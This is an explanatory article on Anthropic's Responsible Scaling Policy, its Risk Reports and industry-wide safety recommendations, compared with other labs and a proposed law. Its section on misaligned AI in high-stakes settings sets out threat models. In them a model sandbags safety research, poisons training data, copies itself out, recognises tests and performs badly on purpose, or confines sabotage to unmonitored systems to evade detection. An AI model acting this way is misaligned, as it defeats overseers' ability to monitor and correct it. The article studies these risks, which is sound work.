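# Industry-wide recommendations in AI risk reports: what the labs share and what can be enforced

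## Risk reports, recommendations and commitments

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the most capable level. Many of these companies have a safety framework, which is a standing policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Some also publish risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the danger their models pose, taking their safeguards into account. In Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "catastrophic" refers only to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

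Anthropic also uses these documents to recommend what every frontier developer should do, and it does not promise to do all of it alone. The policy's central table lists the company's own plans in one column and more ambitious recommendations for the industry in the next. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic compares its practice with those recommendations. The wording does not always distinguish commitments from recommendations, and a reader who takes every line as a promise will overestimate what Anthropic has committed to.

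### System cards and risk reports

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card with its test results. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, gives results from a suite of hacking tests and concludes that the two models have stronger cyber capabilities than any the company had released before. A Risk Report is broader. The first, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models used only internally. It covers security controls, filters and monitoring as well as what the models can do. In it, Anthropic also judges how large each risk is and whether the benefits justify it.

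The second report, from August 2026, covered an unreleased "Model 2", apparently more powerful than the company's best public model, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plan to release it, so no system card was due. The report also disclosed a failure that no test of a model's abilities could have revealed. Classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

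The February report has a section on each of four dangers: AI systems that sabotage the organisation using them, AI that automates research in sensitive fields, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Each section covers the threat, the relevant models, their capabilities and the safeguards, then gives a rating and a comparison with the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage and from known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which had replaced the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". Axios attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

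The ratings have to cover both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk, which Anthropic estimated in February by asking how dangerous things would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. A lab's marginal risk can be small while the absolute risk is large, if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may still go ahead in that situation, but it must publish what it knows of its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,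 a body that appoints directors, must also approve it.

Anthropic has committed to publishing a report every three to six months. Each report describes the company as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report came out on the 14th, exactly 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July. Reports cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic identifies such an internal model between reports, it must produce a separate analysis within 30 days of making that judgement. It had not published a third report by early December 2026, and has until mid-February 2027 to do so.

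### From if-then rules to Risk Reports

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind from any company. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy's core was the if-then commitment, which requires the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passes a capability threshold (a described level of ability). Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which it activated for relevant models in May 2025, calls for stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic (2026), explaining its later rewrite of the policy, writes that it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to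 define them once it better understood the capabilities involved.

The reports developed alongside the policy. Anthropic regards a Safeguards Report of May 2025 as a prototype. In October 2025 it published its *2025 pilot risk report*, which covered sabotage risk as of that summer. Anthropic showed the passages it had redacted to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. It published another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that this model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Instead of relying on that judgement alone, it had promised a report on each clearly more capable model.

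Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It cited a collective action problem, saying that the world may be no safer if one careful lab stops while others carry on. Version 3.0 separated the company's plans from its recommendations and introduced regular Risk Reports.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with if-then commitments and ASLs |
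| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards; longer interval between full assessments; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for weapons help to moderately resourced states; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
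| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit freedom to pause in cases the policy does not cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again; coverage dates; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

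Anthropic's policy page, which the company last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

### Four kinds of statement

Version 3.4 mixes statements of four kinds, and they differ a good deal in what they oblige Anthropic to do.

| Kind | Definition | Example from version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide recommendation | What all frontier developers should do, which the author does not promise to do alone | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" against the possibility that its models commit sabotage which makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
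| Company commitment | A measure the company says it will take whatever its competitors do | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" |
| Public goal | A target the company announces and grades itself on, without firmly promising to reach it | "Achieve an 'eyes on everything' state for our internal AI development" |
| Competitor-contingent commitment | A promise that takes effect only if rivals behave in a stated way or are clearly behind | If Anthropic is in the lead: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" |

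The recommendation is easy to recognise. It concerns any frontier developer, its verb is "should", and Anthropic writes of the recommendations as a group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". (A strong argument, the standard that recurs in them, is a reasoned and evidenced case that a stated catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.)

The sentence about Risk Reports also fits the definition of a company commitment, since it names Anthropic, sets a deadline and doesn't mention rivals. Other company commitments are looser than their wording suggests. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It can therefore weaken a safeguard without breaking this commitment if it discloses the change, although it adds that it should try hard to ensure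 that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it only "expects" to meet the corresponding recommendation, because attackers adapt.

"Eyes on everything" is Anthropic's public goal of keeping centralised records of all critical AI development work and having AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It looks like a commitment because it appears in the policy under the words "We will", in the column for the company's own plans. But Anthropic explains in a footnote that this column only summarises other parts of the policy and associated documents. The item also appears in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, where it is due by 1 January 2027. Anthropic writes that Roadmap goals are "not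 hard commitments".

Anthropic does log each Roadmap goal it completes, delays, changes or drops, and the log to October 2026 includes examples of each. One goal was to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's archive of former goals, shows that the company had "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027. It met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system that matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic also moved a deadline for experimental security projects from May to September 2026 to free resources for other security work. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of one of these projects, a prototype of a highly secure research environment, but reported in the same entry that it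 had not focused on the matching physical security controls. Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own results, though outsiders can at least compare its judgments with the original wording of the goals.

The Roadmap and the policy can also become inconsistent. On 19 October Anthropic retired its Roadmap goal on keeping Claude in line with its constitution, the public document that defines how the model should behave. Version 3.4 of the policy, which is still in force, lists systematic alignment assessments under "We will" for the stage when AI can automate research. Anthropic continues to run such assessments, so the practical difference may be small, but it is unclear which text a critic should hold the company to.

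Competitor-contingent commitments depend on facts about other companies. In the table's example, Anthropic must delay if it has built, or will imminently build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make such arguments themselves, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

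A pause is therefore poor evidence that a company is keeping a promise. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on 30 November 2026. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Under the policy, Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit. A company that pauses by choice can also resume when it chooses, without first meeting the condition that a commitment would set.

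### When a commitment binds

A commitment is binding when someone other than the company can detect a breach and penalize the company for it. Even then, the commitment is weak if the company can change the rule before anyone applies it.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to evaluate its models every three months. When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. The delay hardly mattered, but the episode showed that the rule was not binding. Anthropic had found the breach in its own review, the policy gave no outsider the means to penalise it, and the company was free to change the rule. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, for the reasonable purpose of avoiding rushed tests, which are worse tests.

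A broken commitment is easiest to detect when the promised act is public. Anyone can tell whether a Risk Report is late, but only insiders can see whether a filter ran on a particular stream of chats. For cases like the second, Anthropic relies largely on staff and invited reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report; before version 3.4 of the policy, all staff with regular clearance received it. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Reviewers of the reports themselves can examine the substance more closely, but the terms of their access matter. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and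 Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of the August report. It did not use that right, and METR expects different terms in future.

Penalties for breaching Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are harder to find. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, and Anthropic itself takes corrective action after a substantiated report of a breach. Outsiders can criticise the company, and bad publicity may hurt it, but nobody can be sure of causing it. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and meets its obligations under laws such as California's SB 53 mainly through separate documents, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

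The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, so outsiders can follow revisions but cannot block them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 made the largest revision, replacing this central promise with the more limited plans and the recommendations. Anthropic explained that it had chosen to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels" of capability. On that account, the company did not break the promise, because it withdrew it before the hardest conditions attached to it came true.

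## What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry

Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk acceptable regardless of what its rivals do, but it still describes what it thinks safety would take. The description is in the last column of a table in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For each of four dangers, the table gives a threshold, Anthropic's own plan, and its recommendation for every frontier developer.

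| Danger | Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
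| Novel chemical and biological weapons | AI that can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for better-resourced attackers; security near RAND SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
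| Automated research | AI that can replace a lab's researchers, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably stems from automation | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments, better attacks on its own safeguards, reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments about state-backed users, insiders and the models themselves; security near RAND SL4; controls that reach the chief executive |

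Anthropic calls these recommendations the "north star" for its planning and public policy work, and hopes to make them more specific over time. The table has no row for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks a company has to deal with it in practice.

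### The "strong argument" standard

All four recommendations first require a developer to "make a strong argument" that a particular catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to define what a developer has to show. It therefore offers the measures in the last column as examples, using phrases such as "this will likely require". A developer could use quite different methods if its argument was strong enough.

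Anthropic's standard gives no figure for "significantly" and doesn't fix the point of comparison. Suppose a lab's new model is about as dangerous as models that its rivals already sell. The lab can easily argue that the model adds little danger to the world as it is, but it might have no argument if the comparison is with a world without any such models. For one threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but it does not extend that baseline to the recommendation in the same row.

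The February Risk Report comes closest to giving a number. It explains a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as, for example, a proportional rise of 50 per cent or more, so a rise from 2 to 3 per cent would qualify. But Anthropic uses the figure to explain which sabotage scenarios it prioritises, and a developer could not safely infer that a rise of 40 per cent would be acceptable.

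The table also omits what a developer should do if it cannot make the argument. Presumably the developer should hold the model back, and Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors call for delay in some circumstances. A regulator who copied the recommendation into law would have to add that requirement.

Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must submit arguments and which arguments are good enough. If national regulators do this, it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, since developers might otherwise gravitate to the most lenient. Until then, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Anthropic would also let a developer cover a whole category of models in one analysis, and it wants to spare smaller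 companies unnecessary work.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's own arguments. In February the company rated the risk from automated research "very low", but an outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating.

### Known and novel weapons

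The threshold for known weapons concerns people with something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. To defend against them, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers (filters that screen conversations) at least as robust as its first generation, control which trusted users are exempt from these filters, look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and maintain a number of security controls. Its industry-wide recommendation is for a result rather than specific defences. Individuals and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights.

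In this row, Anthropic promises to run defences, but its recommendation for the industry is to show that they work. If someone published a jailbreak that beat every classifier, Anthropic could still have all its promised controls in place without meeting the recommendation. The security demand is modest. The policy mentions precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates and third-party applications.

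The gap is much wider for novel weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to design and deploy a new agent. A model crosses the threshold if it can do that specialist's job for a weapon that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. It recommends that developers build safeguards that withstand even well-resourced attackers, which "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4".

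RAND, a research organisation, distinguishes five levels of security for model weights. The fourth, SL4, should stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, chiefly those of states. The fifth is for those organisations' top-priority operations. ASL-3 falls well short of SL4 in at least one respect, because since May 2025 it has not required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees whom a state has compromised. Anthropic's reason was that weapons help was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a jailbreak than through stolen weights. This fits the first row better than the second, where the main concern is a single well-funded team.

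Anthropic also recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the recommendations. The requirement is therefore most demanding for a lab that acts alone, and it eases as more of the lab's potential attackers join such a regime. In the row on known weapons, Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommendation, but it doesn't say this about novel weapons.

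In February this gap had little practical effect. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give well-resourced teams meaningful help with novel weapons. Its only safeguard specific to this danger was to keep monitoring capabilities, though it might add classifiers later. For known weapons, it applied the full ASL-3 protections to Opus 4.6 and kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, which relies on lighter measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. It planned to keep searching for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and to develop its controls on users exempt from the filters.

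The August report applied a different threshold for novel weapons from the February report, which Anthropic wrote under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic revised the threshold in May. The February version covered weapons with potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current version also includes comparable damage, but it counts only AI that replaces scarce experts. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others. A model that helped a team in another way, such as by making many mediocre scientists more productive, might never cross the threshold.

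Anthropic had to revise its February verdict on known weapons because the gap in its classifiers, reported by The Next Web, included the month of the first report. The blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade". It lists known weapons as one of two categories where the assessed severity rose, though neither went above "low". The February argument was weaker than it looked because it relied on classifiers that were not running everywhere, and readers of the report could not have found that out.

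### Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings

The third threshold depends on both what a system can do and how people use it. It applies once an organisation relies heavily on AI that has broad access to sensitive assets and some ability to act independently and conceal what it does. Anthropic expects the first cases to arise inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Cases may arise in governments later.

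For sabotage risk, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the resulting risk. It recommends that developers show that sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a catastrophe will not happen. A company could carry out the plan by publishing a frank report that the danger was high, but it would not meet the recommendation. Anthropic expects to meet both but does not guarantee it, because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

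While the risk is merely plausible, the policy lets a developer base its argument mostly on what its models are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add other evidence, including restrictions on the models' access, code review, internal monitoring, and signs that the models are not inclined to deceive. In February Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous and consistent goals, and that it was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for this. The company hoped to improve its tests and safeguards as models became better at subverting them.

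The August argument is longer and more formal. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out its structure. Anthropic names eight routes to catastrophe, which fall into pairs:

- A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it.
- It could help future misaligned models by planting flaws in code or by poisoning training data.
- It could copy itself out of the company or run without authorisation inside it.
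- It could interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then sorts misalignment that arises naturally and acts through these routes into three kinds: misalignment that is already known, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across a wide range of inputs), and unknown misalignment that depends on particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

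| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm it would cause | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

A product is small if any one factor is small enough, so Anthropic doesn't have to show that every factor is low. It can accept that known misalignment certainly exists, because it argues that the examples so far do little harm and that monitoring would catch more harmful ones. It makes separate claims about misalignment that arises through other routes and misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, and rates both risks "low".

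Most of this depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to monitor and test them. If the claim is true, an absence of suspicious behaviour is good evidence that little is wrong. But a capable deceiver would also show no suspicious behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But the evidence comes from tests in which models did poorly at hiding their reasoning and actions, and a model that recognised the tests might perform badly on purpose.

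Anthropic argues that a model trying to do harm would try repeatedly, and that many of its attempts would happen where monitoring operates, so staff would notice at least one and act. If monitoring caught one attempt in ten, for example, the chance of catching at least one of 30 independent attempts would be about 96 per cent. But the attempts would not be independent if the model could tell which systems had no monitoring and confined itself to those, and 30 attempts would then be no easier to catch than one. Mowshowitz adds that the dangerous behaviour may look no different from the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. The company had, after all, taken a long time to notice that models had unintended internet access in more than 140,000 test runs.

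Based on its own claims, Anthropic would have rated the risk from the eight routes "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz agrees with "low" but rejects some of the reasoning, above all the claim that a list of eight routes is enough, and wants better evidence that Anthropic could stop a model from copying itself out. The LessWrong summary credits Anthropic with trying to formalise the problem but calls many of the individual arguments "hand-wavy". Both readers are sympathetic, but neither found the argument strong. The recommendation depends on the strength of the argument, so a low rating does not settle whether a company has met it.

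### The threshold for automated research

The fourth row covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large expert teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because models are already strong there, progress is easier to measure, and faster AI research would bring on every other danger in the table sooner. The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases.

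In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

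Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition, as the policy's example shows. Suppose a lab normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, so its effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, and its effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input to research may not double the progress.

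Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, which settled a case raised in internal discussion, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that AI may then only be making up for a slowdown from other causes, and that the trend could continue. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

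In February Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was "far from" able to automate research fully. As safeguards, it continued to monitor research capabilities and check for dangerous goals, and it hoped to develop new tests because models were nearing the top scores on the existing ones. By August the tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is, so high scores were no longer much evidence of how close a model was to full automation. On one measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mowshowitz reports 62.8 per cent for the unreleased Model 2, against 54.8 per cent for the earlier Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code. AI was making research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe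 that AI had doubled the speed. It therefore held, with less confidence than in February, that it had not crossed the threshold.

### What followed when Anthropic crossed it

Anthropic changed its position in the autumn, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended version of its S-1, the registration document that companies file with the US securities regulator, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, AP (2026) had reported an independent estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The estimate supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because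 the policy compares progress with a period when AI contributed little, and it is unclear whether that was still the case a year before.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this can be true alongside the filing, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by defining the threshold as a doubling that Anthropic may "observe or expect". A threshold that a company can cross on expectation gives it time to prepare before a dangerous model exists, but it also rests on forecasts and internal data that outsiders can hardly check. Still, Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, after revising it twice. Mowshowitz had predicted in August that a lab which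 technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would adjust the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic recommends that a developer make three strong arguments. The first is that neither the product nor stolen weights will make any user, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic again suggests security near SL4, which is arguably too low. A leading state that badly wanted the weights would make stealing them a top priority, and RAND's SL5 is the level meant for such operations.

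The second argument concerns people inside the company. Even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Insiders may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and they may be able to alter a model. Anthropic recommends an internal usage policy, backed by some combination of restricted access, controls and monitoring, that nobody can easily get around, "up to and including the company's CEO". The February Risk Report helps to explain why the CEO is included. AI that rapidly accelerates research could upset the balance of power within and between countries even if it remains under human control, and whoever directs it would then be a danger themselves.

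The last argument is that the models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. It resembles the one in the misalignment row but must meet a higher standard, because by this stage AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. Anthropic wants developers to carefully examine whether models could have manipulated the evidence.

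Anthropic's plans for itself are less demanding on each point. On security, it plans "moonshot" projects to explore unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, but sets no date for reaching SL4. Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May that early discussions had left it sceptical about one such approach, isolated networks, for the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. On insiders, it plans the "eyes on everything" system, but this would detect misuse rather than prevent it, and the plan doesn't mention the chief executive. On the models' goals, Anthropic has continued its alignment assessments.

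Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, rather than to meet this recommendation. A company could lead the industry and still fall far short of the recommendation if its competitors were even further behind.

| Consequence of crossing the threshold | Status for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Strong arguments about state-backed users, insiders and the models themselves | Industry-wide recommendation |
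| Security near SL4; controls that reach the chief executive | Industry-wide recommendation |
| Moonshot security projects; "eyes on everything"; better internal searches for jailbreaks | Public goals |
| Delay until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Competitor-contingent commitment |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Company commitment, if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and is significantly redacted |

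Outside review is the only new duty in this list that does not depend on what competitors do, and the policy describes it in two ways. In the table, Anthropic plans to publish Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one qualified and disinterested party, with no further condition. The detailed section on reviews makes one compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions are too extensive for a public reader to judge the conclusions. Because the table summarises the rest of the policy, the narrower wording presumably applies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review whether or not the company has crossed the threshold, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report.

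The November announcement leaves it unclear when the duty begins. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has concluded that the company as a whole has crossed this threshold, based on future models, but that Mythos 5.2 probably has not. If the next Risk Report covers only models like Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could argue that no review is due. A critic could answer that the threshold is either met or not, and that the policy says the threshold is "intended to reflect" the definition of highly capable models. The policy leaves such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

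The fourth row does not call for a pause, so Anthropic went beyond its plan in that row when it halted general releases at the end of November. The company also had not told investors that it would slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original October filing to mean that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but to pace frontier AI development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

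## What other labs recommend and what labs ask of governments

Anthropic's list of what every frontier developer should do is unusually detailed, but other labs have also begun to address the whole industry. They recommend changes in practice to other developers, who can act on them at once or ignore them. They also ask governments for rules, which would apply to the lab making the request too but have no effect until officials adopt them. The two are easy to confuse, but a lab can support a bill without urging anyone to follow its terms in the meantime.

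### Recommendations in the labs' safety frameworks

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest equivalent to the last column of Anthropic's table. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended a security level on RAND's scale for each of its capability thresholds. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so the levels may have changed. It recommended the same level as Anthropic for automated research. For weapons, it recommended much weaker security than the near-SL4 level that Anthropic recommends against well-funded teams, though the two companies define their thresholds differently.

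Google DeepMind described these measures as recommendations for the industry collectively. It reasoned that strong security at one lab does little for society if other labs with similar models don't have it too, since a thief can steal from the least protected one. It also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. Anthropic attaches the same reservation to its recommendations, but it keeps a separate list of things it plans to do regardless of what other labs do.

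OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also published frameworks in 2025. Each company explained how it would assess and protect its own models, but none made comparable recommendations to the industry. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI mentioned its rivals only to reserve the right to adjust its requirements if one of them released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

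None of the five companies' 2025 frameworks provided for a periodic company-wide report like Anthropic's. The companies planned to assess each model separately, which could miss a failure like Anthropic's lack of filters on contractor chats.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) recommends a law requiring periodic reports from large AI developers. The law would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

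A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year that it had done so. It would have to report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. At least every six months, it would also have to publish a risk report on its models' capabilities, the threats it is tracking, its safeguards, and the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's proposed test for redactions, someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk to someone with all the developer's information.

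The proposal differs from Anthropic's own policy in both directions.

| Subject | Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy | What Anthropic asks governments to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Every three to six months | At least every six months |
| Outside review of risk reports | Compulsory only for a highly capable model and a heavily redacted report, or if the Trust requests it | Regular, starting within six months of the law's enactment |
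| Security | Recommends roughly SL4 for novel weapons and automated research | A programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", with no level named |
| Cyberattacks | Not among the four dangers | One of four risks that developers must test for |
| Burden of proof | Recommends that the developer make a strong argument against catastrophe | An agency could act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe |

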